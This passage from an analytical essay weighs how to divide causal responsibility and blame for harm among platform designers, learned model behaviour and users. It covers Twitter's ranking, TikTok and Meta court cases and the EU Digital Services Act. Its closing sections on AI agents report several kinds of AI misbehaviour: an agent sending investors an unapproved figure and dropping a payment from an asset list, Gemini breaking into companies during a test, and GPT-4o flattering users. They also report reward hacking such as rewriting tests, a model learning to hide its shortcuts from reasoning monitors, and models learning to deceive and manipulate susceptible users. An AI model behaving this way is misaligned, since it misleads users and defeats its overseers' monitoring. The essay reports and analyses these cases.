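Third, the control may introduce its own bias. Suppose Musk replied to many right-leaning accounts, but to left-leaning ones only when their posts were unusually gripping, and gripping posts also did well in the ranked feed. Among the accounts he replied to, the left-leaning ones would then be more gripping on average, so comparing the two sides within this group would make the ranking look more favourable to the left than it was. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, warns that controlling for a mediator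 in this situation can produce an apparent direct effect where none exists. It can also hide a real one, so the p-value of 0.92 is weaker evidence against a political preference than it looks.

It is also unclear whether the replies count as user feedback or as a designer's act. Musk wrote them as a user, but he owned the company and could change how much they mattered.

### Shares that add up to 300%

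Agitating posts gain reach only when a designer counts replies, a model has learned which posts draw them, and users reply. Even a perfect estimate of the indirect effect would not explain why these posts gain reach.

Designer intent, learned behaviour and user feedback can also influence one another. *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (2022) found that engagement with contentious accounts, mainly on the right, rose after Musk bought the company. The study attributes the rise to sympathetic users who arrived because Musk had signalled looser moderation, but leaves open the possibility that a bias in the algorithm also contributed. If the study is right, the owner's public statements helped produce the feedback that the model then learned from.

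The angry post at the top of Ines's feed is a simpler case with the same structure. Removing the reply weight, the model's reliance on similar users or those users' replies put the calm post first, so all three were necessary. Courts often use a *but-for test*, under which an act is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Here the test attributes the whole effect to each of the three causes, so the shares add up to 300%.

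Epidemiologists know this problem well. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, discusses the share of a disease that researchers attribute to one risk factor:

attributable fraction = (overall risk − risk among the unexposed) ÷ overall risk

When researchers separately calculate the fraction of cases attributable to each factor, the fractions usually add up to more than 100%, because preventing any one of several necessary causes would have prevented the same case. For example, a heart attack can be attributable to both high blood pressure and high cholesterol.

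Studies of feeds that look at one characteristic at a time have the same problem. *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* (2023) found that unreliable posts about climate change got additional amplification of 24.3 on the study's scale if they leaned right and 6 if they leaned left. It also found a very large increase for verified authors. Some of the right-leaning posts presumably came from verified authors, so adding the two results would count part of the effect twice.

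The but-for test can also give shares that are too small. Ferey and Dehez's *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (2016) starts with two careless campers whose fires merge and burn down a lodge. Either fire would have been enough, so neither was necessary, and under the test neither camper is responsible. Similarly, if the reported special rule and the model's ordinary tendency to favour popular accounts would each have put Musk's posts at the top, a test that removed only the rule would show no effect.

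### An equal split

Ferey and Dehez propose the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. In its formula, v(S) is the effect that would occur if only the causes in the set S were present, n is the number of causes and s is the number in S:

share of cause i = sum, over every S that contains i, of [(s − 1)! × (n − s)! ÷ n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

This amounts to adding the causes one by one in a random order, crediting each with what it adds, and averaging over all the orders. In Ines's case, whichever two causes come first add nothing, and the last one puts the angry post on top. Each cause comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit.

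The split is not always equal. In one of Ferey and Dehez's examples, fish die if a pond contains more than 75 units of poison. One firm pours in 50 units and two others pour in 30 each. Under the but-for test, only the first firm is to blame, because the fish would still have died if either one of the others had poured in nothing. The Shapley value assigns two thirds of the blame to the first firm and a sixth to each of the others, which seems fairer.

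A good argument for the rule is that it is the only one that always divides the exact total, gives nothing to a cause that never adds anything, treats interchangeable causes equally, and gives the same answer whether one divides two harms together or one at a time. But the result depends on choices made before the calculation.

Each party's share depends partly on how the causes are counted. The designer chose both the reply weight and a model that relies on similar users, so one could assign the designer two thirds of the effect. If the replies came from two groups of users and both groups were necessary, counting each group separately would give four causes with a quarter each, and the users' share would rise from a third to a half.

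The split also depends on what is measured. Each cause gets a third of the effect on the angry post's *rank*, but the shares differ for its *score*, which rises from 0.07 to 0.26 when all three causes are present. Of this 0.19 increase, the weight adds 0.04 alone, the other two causes add 0.03 together, and the remaining 0.12 occurs only when all three are present. The Shapley value gives the weight 0.04 plus a third of 0.12, which is 0.08, or 42% of the increase. The other two causes get 29% each.

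Levine cites the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who thought it meaningless to divide causation into shares when several factors jointly determine an outcome. That may be too strong, since a company deciding what to fix first could use a rough ranking. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) suggests that numerical shares may still rank causes by importance, even if the numbers themselves have no clear meaning. But even a ranking requires knowing what would happen under every combination of causes, and outsiders can test very few of these on a live platform.

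Causal shares, whether 100% or a third, do not measure blame. The hypothetical firms Alder and Birch ran the same code, so every causal share is the same at both, but only Alder had a study showing the harm. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) uses the Shapley value to divide blame within a group, but only after considering how far people believed they could prevent the outcome and how great a burden preventing it would have been. The Third Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, similarly divides damages first by causation and then by responsibility. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) shows that a version of the Shapley value with unequal weights matches these two steps. The weights have to come from a judgement about responsibility, which the causal analysis cannot supply.

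### What each method can separate

Finding out which causes contributed to an effect is a more modest aim than assigning each one a percentage. The methods differ a good deal in what they can show.

| Method | Designer's choices | Learned behaviour | User feedback | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | Hand-written rules, and weights if published | What the model predicts, but not what it has learned | Which reactions count | The trained model, its data and staff messages |
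| Company test of one weight | The effect of that weight | Little, if the model stays the same | Little in a short test | A longer test with retraining, and the reasons for the choice |
| Switching ranking on or off at random | Only as part of a combined effect | Only as part of a combined effect | Whether ranking changes whom people follow | Tests that change one part at a time |
| Comparing a user's two feeds | Only as part of a combined effect | Only as part of a combined effect | Whether the feed matches follows or stated wishes | Tests of single weights, and a baseline free of past ranking |
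| Sock puppets and counterfactual bots | Little, because the code stays the same | What the system infers from a history | The effect of one account's actions, but not of everyone's | Records of what real users choose |
| Moving posts within a feed | Nothing about the platform's own choices | Nothing | How posts affect readers' feelings and behaviour | Evidence that the platform promotes such posts |
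| Regression across accounts | Nothing about a weight that all accounts share | Which characteristics may bring reach | Which characteristics may draw reactions | The causal order of the characteristics |
| Internal documents | What staff wanted and knew | Effects the company had noticed | What staff thought reactions meant | An experiment to confirm the effect |

Evidence is especially strong when it combines a company's test of one weight with documents recording why the company kept that weight. The test shows what the weight does, and the documents show whether staff knew about that effect. Outsiders usually have neither, and combining several weaker methods only partly makes up for this.

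### The same data under different intentions

A special boost, a bug in the handling of replies or an ordinary preference for a popular account could each explain the rise in Musk's reach from 94 to 179 people. Even if there was a boost, its purpose is uncertain. Platformer reported internal estimates that Musk's posts were appearing only about half as often as some engineers thought they should, so some engineers may have seen the boost as fixing a fault.

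Mollman reports that Musk cited six months of likes and views in his defence, but these figures do not show whether the ranking favoured him. They compare his reach with its own past, whereas the researchers compared two feeds at the same time. If the ranking had favoured Musk for all six months, both sets of figures could be accurate.

The researchers began recording feeds on February 11, only two days before the date Platformer gives for the boost. A sudden jump on February 13 would count against the idea that the ranking had merely favoured a popular account all along, though there is little earlier data to compare it with. It also would not show whether the engineers thought they were doing Musk a favour or fixing a fault.

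The broader gain for right-leaning accounts is just as ambiguous. A manager might keep a high reply weight to encourage conversation, or to help the right after noticing that right-leaning accounts post more agitating material. As with Alder and Birch, the feeds would be identical in either case, and so would the regression results, including the finding of no separate effect for right-leaning accounts. A manager who wanted to help the right could do so without the party labels that readers found in Twitter's code.

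*Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* suggests that Twitter's system may have exposed users to right-wing bias "inadvertently" while pursuing engagement. This is plausible, but data on posts and views cannot show that the bias was inadvertent. It would help to know whether the managers would have kept the same ranking weight if it had favoured the left. The best evidence would be a record of the alternatives they rejected. If they turned down a weight that produced just as much engagement without the slant, a purely commercial explanation would be much harder to believe.

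## When a cause is also responsible

A reply weight of 5 can put an angry post at the top of Ines's feed without anyone being to blame for it. Blame normally requires four things besides causation:

- *Control.* The party could have changed whatever caused the harm.
- *Knowledge.* The party knew that the harm would follow, or could reasonably have foreseen it.
- *An alternative.* The party could have done something better at a reasonable cost.
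- *A duty.* The party owed it to the people harmed to take care.

The ranking model in Ines's case is only a statistical tool for estimating reactions, so any blame for what it learned must fall on a person or a company. The users who replied to similar posts controlled their replies, but they could hardly have foreseen the effect on a stranger's feed. The designer controlled the weight, so any dispute about the designer will mostly be about what the designer knew, what alternatives were available and what duty the designer had.

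In the case of the angry emoji, Facebook had control throughout and knowledge by 2019. Its managers doubted that they had a better alternative, but the results of the final cut in 2020 showed that they did. They could not have been sure in 2019, but they could have tested it on a small share of users.

Duty is the hardest condition to establish from facts about a feed. A newspaper that prints sad news makes some readers sad, yet few people think it owes them cheerful news. Whether a platform owes its users more than a newspaper owes its readers depends on factors such as the users' age and ability to protect themselves, and courts and legislatures often have to decide.

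### Two boosts for one post

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a way to measure responsibility when several causes are at work. They start from a weakness of the but-for test. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made the difference, so the test implies that nobody's vote caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern count a vote as a cause if it *would* have made the difference after some other votes had changed. If k is the smallest number of other changes needed, then:

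degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

In the 11–0 election, five other voters have to switch sides before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

The same formula works for a feed. Suppose a post by a platform's owner has a score of 0.10 and needs more than 0.30 to reach the top. One rule adds 0.25 to the owner's posts, and another adds 0.25 to paying subscribers' posts. The owner is also a subscriber, so the post scores 0.60. If engineers remove either rule, the post still scores 0.35 and stays on top. If they remove both, it drops to 0.10. Each rule becomes decisive after one change, the removal of the other, so k is 1 and each rule's degree of responsibility is 1/2.

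Each of the three causes of the angry post in Ines's feed was decisive in the actual circumstances, so each has a degree of 1. These degrees don't have to add up to a fixed total, unlike the Shapley values, which were a third for each cause.

Under this formula, if a company with one boost adds a second that isn't needed, the first boost's responsibility falls from 1 to 1/2, although the company has done nothing to reduce the harm. Treating all of the company's boosts as a single choice brings the degree of responsibility back to 1, but the answer then depends on how one groups the causes, as it did with the Shapley value.

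Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might be a better name for what they measure. They also note that American courts often refuse to reduce a wrongdoer's liability even when another wrongdoer contributed to the harm. If two people's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment and one thrower has no money, the owner may be able to recover the full $100 from the other.

### Before and after an audit

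Chockler and Halpern treat blame separately, because it depends on what someone believed before acting. They define it as expected responsibility:

degree of blame = sum, over the situations the person thought possible, of (probability × degree of responsibility)

Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. The one with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

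Suppose a designer is deciding whether to keep the reply weight at 5. An audit would give evidence about whether that weight puts angry posts on top. The probabilities below are invented.

| What the weight might be doing | Responsibility if so | Probability before the audit | Probability after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making no difference | 0 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Acting as one of two boosts, either of which would suffice | 1/2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
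| Making the difference by itself | 1 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| *Degree of blame for keeping the weight* | | *0.15* | *0.90* |

The weight has the same effect on the feed throughout, so its actual responsibility doesn't change. The designer's blame rises because it depends on what the designer believed when deciding. A designer who set the weight to 5 before the audit has a degree of blame of 0.15 for that choice, even if the audit then shows it was harmful. Keeping the weight at 5 after reading the audit is a new decision, with a degree of blame of 0.90.

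On this definition, a designer's degree of blame stays at 0.15 if they never order an audit. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this problem with a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor had no idea of the danger, the degree of blame is 0. But a lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high if it is based on what the doctor should have known.

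Birch, the hypothetical firm that ran the same code as Alder without a study of its effects, is in the doctor's position. If a careful firm would have ordered the audit, Birch's degree of blame is 0.90 rather than 0.15. The formula cannot determine whether a careful firm would have ordered it, because that is a question about duty.

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of their definition of blame. One designer might keep the weight at 5 to make people angry, while another keeps it because every lower weight they tried spread more misinformation. Both could have a degree of blame of 0.90, though most people would judge them very differently. The degree of blame is most useful for comparing what one designer did before and after learning something.

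### The defence that a feed only reflects its users

A company can accept that its feed is harmful and still argue that the harm comes from its users. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The feed follows from what users do.
2. What users do shows what they want.
3. The platform did not cause them to want it.
4. A company that gives people what they want is not responsible for the harm that results.

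TikTok came close to this position in its 2025 risk report to EU regulators. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) quotes the report as attributing risks to adults' well-being to "the way some Adult Users use the Platform". But TikTok also acknowledged that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that watching similar videos repeatedly may harm them even if every video follows the rules.

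A feed depends both on what users do and on a formula that the company chose. With a reply weight of 1 instead of 5, the same behaviour would have put the calm post at the top of Ines's feed. The company also decides what counts as a sign of interest. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the European Commission as objecting that when a user repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, TikTok's system treats this as "positive signs of interest". Someone with an eating disorder might watch such videos compulsively, and designers don't have to treat that as a request for more.

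How well behaviour shows what people want depends on the content. The Instagram user who watches only dog videos probably does want them. Behaviour is a less reliable guide for politics, since Twitter users said they wanted the political posts in their ranked feeds less than those in their newest-first feeds.

The evidence on whether platforms cause people's wants is mixed. Random assignment to X's ranked feed led some people to follow conservative accounts they would not otherwise have followed. On YouTube, however, real users watched more partisan videos than bots that only followed the recommendations. Earlier recommendations may have shaped those users' tastes, but at least some of the demand was probably their own to begin with.

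A company can still be responsible for harm when its users want what they get. In many American states, a bar that keeps serving a drunk customer can be liable if he then drives into someone, even though he wanted the drinks. The principle that people should bear the results of their own choices is most convincing for an adult who understands the risk and endangers only herself, and much less convincing for a child or for an adult whose replies make a stranger's feed angrier.

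The defence therefore works in some cases, but a company has to show that it applies to its own. It would need evidence that its users understood how their behaviour would affect their feeds and wanted the result. Companies are well placed to collect this evidence by asking their users.

### The share of users and creators

Users and creators can still be to blame. A professional commentator who insults opponents because insults get attention may meet all four conditions for blame. The commentator chooses the words, can see their effect in the engagement figures, could write something else, and owes other people basic decency. A platform that rewards insults gives the commentator a motive, but most people do not accept career benefit as an excuse.

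A similar argument applies to users who join in harassing someone. They know the target will read their replies, and they would be doing wrong even on a newest-first feed. Placing all the responsibility on companies would also give them good reason to stop letting adult users choose what to read, since the companies would have to answer for everything those users chose.

This argument is strong for creators and for people who act together, but much weaker for an ordinary user who replies to an angry post. Suppose the model based its estimate for Ines on 1,000 similar users, 40 of whom replied to angry posts like B. At a reply weight of 5, B falls below the calm post A only if 17 or fewer of them reply, so 23 of the 40 would have had to hold back. One person's reply becomes decisive only after 22 others have held back, so its degree of responsibility is 1/23, or about 0.04, compared with 1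 for the designer's weight. The replier's blame is close to zero because she had no reason to think her reply would affect Ines.

If the 40 had instead agreed to push angry posts up other people's feeds by replying to them, it would make sense to treat their replies as one decision. That decision would have a degree of responsibility of 1, and they would have made it knowing its likely effect.

A user's or creator's responsibility does not necessarily reduce the designer's. If a commentator writes an insult for attention and a company knowingly promotes it, each may be fully to blame for its own part. A court awarding damages must still decide how much each pays, but that is a separate question from blame.

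### The Los Angeles verdict

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) describes how a lawsuit in Los Angeles avoided this protection by focusing on the platforms' design, including autoplay and infinite scroll. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified in court as Kaley or KGM, said that social media had hooked her in childhood and worsened her existing mental health problems. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google's YouTube as defendants.

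On March 25, 2026, after deliberating for more than 40 hours over nine days, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms. It also found that each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming the plaintiff and that both had acted with malice (Fortune, 2026). The jury further found that the companies had failed to warn users of the dangers (Schulze and Leib, 2026, *Jury decides YouTube, Meta should pay $6 million in damages*).

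These findings correspond fairly closely to the conditions for blame. Negligence means breaching a duty to take reasonable care, and deciding whether a company did so usually involves comparing what it did with what it could have done. A substantial factor must be more than trivial, but it need not be the only cause. Malice in California law means intending to injure someone or engaging in despicable conduct with wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. It therefore covers harm that a company intended and some harm that it knowingly risked.

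The evidence of what the companies knew included their own research. California Courts' *California jury finds Meta, Google liable for teen's mental distress* (2026) summarises the family's accusation that the platforms were deliberately addictive and targeted teenagers, despite internal research showing possible damage to their mental health. The finding of malice suggests that the jurors accepted much of this accusation. But juries do not publish reasons, so we cannot tell from the verdict which documents persuaded them or which design choices they thought negligent.

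The jury awarded Kaley $6 million, half in compensation and half in punitive damages. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that Meta's share was 70%, or $4.2 million, leaving $1.8 million for YouTube. The jurors divided responsibility by judgement, without using a formula like Shapley's.

Meta responded publicly, according to ABC News, that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex" and that nobody can trace it to one app. The complexity is real, but it is consistent with the finding that Meta was one substantial factor among several. A better reply would be evidence that Kaley would have been just as unwell without Instagram. Neither side could prove directly what would have happened without it, because nobody can observe the same person growing up both ways. Even good experiments measure average effects across groups,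 so a verdict about one person always depends partly on judgement about her history.

YouTube argued at trial that it is a video service, not social media. According to Newser's *Meta, YouTube Found Negligent in 'Bellwether' Trial*, it also argued that Kaley had watched YouTube Shorts for only about a minute a day on average since the feature began in 2020. That figure is relevant to how much harm Shorts could have done, but she was already a teenager by then, so it is little help in judging the effect of the YouTube videos she watched as a small child.

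The companies asked the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and she refused in early June. Meta filed a notice of appeal on July 7. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that YouTube did the same the following Monday and that both companies will submit their arguments later. They are likely to cite Section 230, since their lawyers repeatedly objected during the trial that the evidence was straying into what users had posted.

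The verdict may influence thousands of similar lawsuits, but it is less useful as a guide to harm that comes from ranking. Engineers build autoplay and infinite scroll on purpose, so a jury can assess them without separating the designer's choices from what a model has learned. A plaintiff who blamed a model for learning to rank angry posts highly would have to separate the two, and the companies would have a stronger argument that the case was about other people's posts.

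### Whether a feed is the company's own speech

Two American rulings from 2024 concern the ranking itself. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the US Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that limited how platforms could moderate posts. It sent both cases back to lower courts but explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders posts according to its own content standards, and that the First Amendment protects that expression. The Court expressly left open whether that protection covers feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online".

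*Anderson v. TikTok* concerned a ten-year-old girl, Nylah Anderson, who died after TikTok's "For You" feed showed her a video of a dangerous "blackout challenge". The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, relied on *Moody* to hold that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, so Section 230 did not protect them. The court stressed that TikTok had promoted the video to Nylah even though she had not searched for it. The ruling removed a barrier to her mother's lawsuit but did not decide whether TikTok was at fault.

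Together, the rulings make it risky for a company to claim that its feed only reflects its users. That claim strengthens its argument under Section 230 but may leave the feed without First Amendment protection, because *Moody* left open whether feeds that respond only to user behaviour are protected. If the company instead describes its feed as editorial judgement, it gets First Amendment protection but may lose Section 230 immunity in the Third Circuit.

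The two descriptions may be compatible, however. A newspaper editor expresses a view by choosing which letters to print, but the letters are still other people's speech. In 2025 another federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, held in *M.P. v. Meta* that Section 230 does protect Facebook's ranking, because arranging other people's posts is part of publishing them. American law on this point therefore depends partly on where someone sues.

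The category that *Moody* left open may also be small, because few large feeds respond *solely* to what users do. X's ranking responds mainly to behaviour, but it also filters out gore and lowers the scores of posts when several come from the same author, both standards the company chose.

### Europe's duty to assess the risk

The European Union's Digital Services Act avoids much of the argument over causes by imposing a duty before anyone has proved harm. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, explains that the largest platforms must assess serious risks to society, including risks to mental health and elections, from their design and algorithms "or from the use made of their services". A company therefore cannot escape the duty by showing that a risk comes from its users. It must also take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risk. A firm like Birch could be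 in breach simply for failing to assess its risks.

On November 6, 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, applied this duty to TikTok's ranking. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, it explains its concern that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends, which can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that officials deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. They obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos, but said they did not need the exact algorithm.

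That is reasonable for the Commission's purpose, which was to judge whether TikTok had assessed and reduced a risk. The Commission did not have to determine how much of the repetition came from a ranking weight and how much from something the model had learned, because TikTok controlled both.

TikTok had identified some of the risks itself, so the dispute is partly over whether it did enough. Its main safeguard, "dispersion", is meant to break up runs of similar videos. The Commission considers this ineffective and says that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. Isola adds that TikTok supported its claim to have lowered the risk with the number of rule-breaking videos it had removed. That number doesn't measure how well a safeguard works for videos that follow the rules.

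Blame is harder to assign when a company withholds a safeguard in order to test it. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, of the case of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. TikTok had placed him in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom it withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A company needs a control group to find out whether a safeguard works, and nobody can know whether this one would have saved him. But the test shows that TikTok had control, suspected a danger and had at least a possible alternative. A short trial of an unproven safeguard is defensible, but continuing to withhold it after the results showed a benefit would be much harder to excuse.

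The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly ask for and rely less on signals such as viewing time. Its KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, would ban platforms from relying only on engagement to choose what children see. A company could then no longer defend a child's feed by saying it reflected what the child had watched.

TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The findings are preliminary, and TikTok can challenge the evidence before the Commission decides whether to fine it up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover. The Commission also made preliminary findings about addictive design against TikTok in February and against Facebook and Instagram in July. It has already fined companies under the Act for other failures, including the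 shopping site AliExpress, which it fined €550 million in July over illegal products (Chávarri, *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*, 2026). Peers notes that the courts have not settled whether individuals can sue under the Act, so a European in Kaley's position might have to rely on national law.

The Act also requires independent audits, but a company learns more from them only if the auditors test the feed. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, found that the first round of audits differed greatly in how they checked whether platforms explained their recommenders and let users change them. YouTube's auditor compared recommendations before and after a setting changed. Facebook's seems to have worked mostly from documents, and X's could not run its planned tests because it lacked the resources.

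The duty to report risks each year creates a record of what a company knew. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on December 3, concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission argues that Meta identified the risk, but that the risk remained largely unchanged across the company's first four annual reports. A company can't avoid a breach by leaving such a risk out of its reports, because failing to assess a risk is also a breach.

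## Tracing an AI agent's harmful act to its source

A recommender system affects people by choosing what they see, while an AI agent takes actions, using tools over many steps to reach a goal such as booking a flight or selling an insurance policy. Most agents run on a large language model. One company, the developer, trains the model, and another, the *deployer*, often puts it to work. When an agent harms someone, the harm can still come from the developer's choices, the model's learned behaviour or users' feedback, but each takes a new form. The harm can also come from the deployer or the tools.

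### What corresponds to what

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a developer shapes a language model. Staff take a model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals and their weights influence the model's behaviour, much as ranking weights influence a feed. But unlike a new ranking weight, a new reward weight has no effect until the developer trains the model further. Standing instructions, which the model receives before each conversation, are much easier to change.

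| Source | In a ranked feed | In an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's choices | Objective, ranking weights, filters | Reward signals, standing instructions, safeguards |
| Learned behaviour | Patterns in predicted reactions | Habits formed in training |
| Users | Clicks, replies, follows, watch time | Ratings, requests, stored memory of earlier conversations |
| Deployer | Usually the same company | The firm that adds its own instructions and decides what the agent may do |
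| Tools | Little equivalent | Search results, databases, email, payment systems |

A user has more direct influence over an agent than over a feed, because she can ask it for something harmful. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which Marcus, a startup founder, was closing his company and had an agent running on GPT-5.5 deal with his investors. The agent sent them a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, and later removed a $35,000 payment to Marcus from a list of assets. Marcus's requests were plainly a cause, but they did not make the outcome inevitable, since the model refused to send the figure in another run of the same scenario.

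Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a hacking test. A model in such a test is told to hack something, so an investigator would need to know which targets the testers had named and how well they had isolated the test system, as well as what the model had learned.

### Flattery that users liked

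On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. ChatGPT was answering questions rather than acting through tools, but developers use similar training for agents.

OpenAI's explanation involves all three sources. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the model learned to give them. OpenAI believes this and other changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. Stored memory of past conversations made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

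OpenAI did not intend the model to flatter users, and its published rules for the model discourage flattery. Staff had been discussing the risk for some time, but no test before the launch measured it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but a small A/B test suggested that users liked the new version, and OpenAI followed the users' preference. The case seems to fall between suspecting a harm and failing to look for it, because the testers had noticed a problem but mostly described it as a matter of tone and style.

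By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI knew the behaviour was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day. It therefore left a known effect in place for a day or two, while Facebook left the known effect of its angry emoji in place for many months.

The new instructions removed much of the harm even though, by OpenAI's account, instructions had not caused it. A successful repair therefore doesn't always identify the source. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, but neither statement reports a training run that left out only the ratings. Without such a run, the ratings are a likely cause, but the size of their effect is unknown.

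### A change to Grok's instructions

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up alleged violence against white people in South Africa. xAI, quoted in VentureBeat, said somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's standing instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change required Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its policies.

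If so, somebody clearly intended the result, but it is less clear that the company did. An employee who evades a review is not carrying out the company's wishes, and the company is then at fault for having a review that was easy to evade. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. That earlier incident gave xAI reason to know that its controls were weak.

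xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, add checks so that employees could not change them without a review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Publishing instructions is more informative than publishing most of a ranking system's code, because anyone can read a sentence that tells a chatbot what to say about South Africa. It would not reveal a habit that came from training. The Decoder (2025) reported that Grok had also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, and that xAI had not clarified whether the May 14 change was responsible. xAI could have tested this in an afternoon by asking the same questions many times with and without the altered instructions.

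### A penalty that taught silence

Models that learn from rewards sometimes find *reward hacks*, shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. For example, an agent that has to make a program pass a test might rewrite the test. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read this reasoning to catch such shortcuts.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26%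 more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model began with 100 hacks and ended with 126. The number it mentioned in its reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number it did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Anyone who counted only the mentioned hacks would have thought the penalty was working.

In a comparable Google run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacks in the other run.

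The source was a designer's error, which took effect through learned behaviour. The engineers misapplied a penalty, and the model learned from it to keep silent about its shortcuts. This silence was not designer intent, because the engineers wanted fewer shortcuts and did not want the model to hide them.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has made similar errors. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical fault exposed about 8% of the Claude Mythos model's written reasoning to the reward function. The fault also affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier, smaller fault had affected one of those two models, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after noticing it. That seems right, and it makes "error" a weaker excuse for the later fault.

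### Models that learned whom to mislead

GPT-4o's training combined so many changes that OpenAI could not easily isolate the effect of user ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already isolated the effect of such ratings in a simulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, and had it talk to other language models that played the users. The simulated users' reactions supplied thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, had the new version talk to users again, and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving. They used about 128,000 different opening situations of four kinds.

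| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs again | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | To say the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A good experience soon afterwards | To leave out the risks |
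| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Simulated recommenders with a similar incentive had learned to change users' tastes to get clicks, but a language model can also lie to its users.

The most worrying result came from the therapy conversations. Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible, so that they gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to give the susceptible users harmful encouragement and treat the others properly. When two openings differed only in the user's character, it gave harmful advice to the gullible user and good advice to the independent one. The model also learned to target susceptible users when the openings did not describe them as gullible.

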